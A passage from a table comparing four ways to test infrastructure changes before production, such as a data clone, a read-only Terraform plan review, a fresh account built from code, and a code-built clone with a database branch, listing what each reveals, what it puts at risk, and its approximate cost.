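| Clone only | How the change behaves with real data and, if test orders arrive, under load | Customer data in the copy; production, if the copy can reach it or if someone repeats the change from memory | About $4, plus upkeep of the cloning scripts |
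| Code and plan, with read-only access | What Terraform would create, change or delete; drift in known resources; current settings and load | Production, if the cloud rejects the change halfway or the reviewer misses a line | Almost nothing for machines, but careful reading of every plan |
| Fresh account built from code | Whether the cloud accepts the change; gaps in the code | Little, if the account has no access to production; old data and manual changes remain untested | About $3.60 with an empty database, plus the work of making the code complete |
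| Clone built from code, with a database branch | All of the above, except servers and scripts that nobody has recorded | Customer data in the branch; production, through differences in load or late changes | About $8 for two clones, plus upkeep and review |
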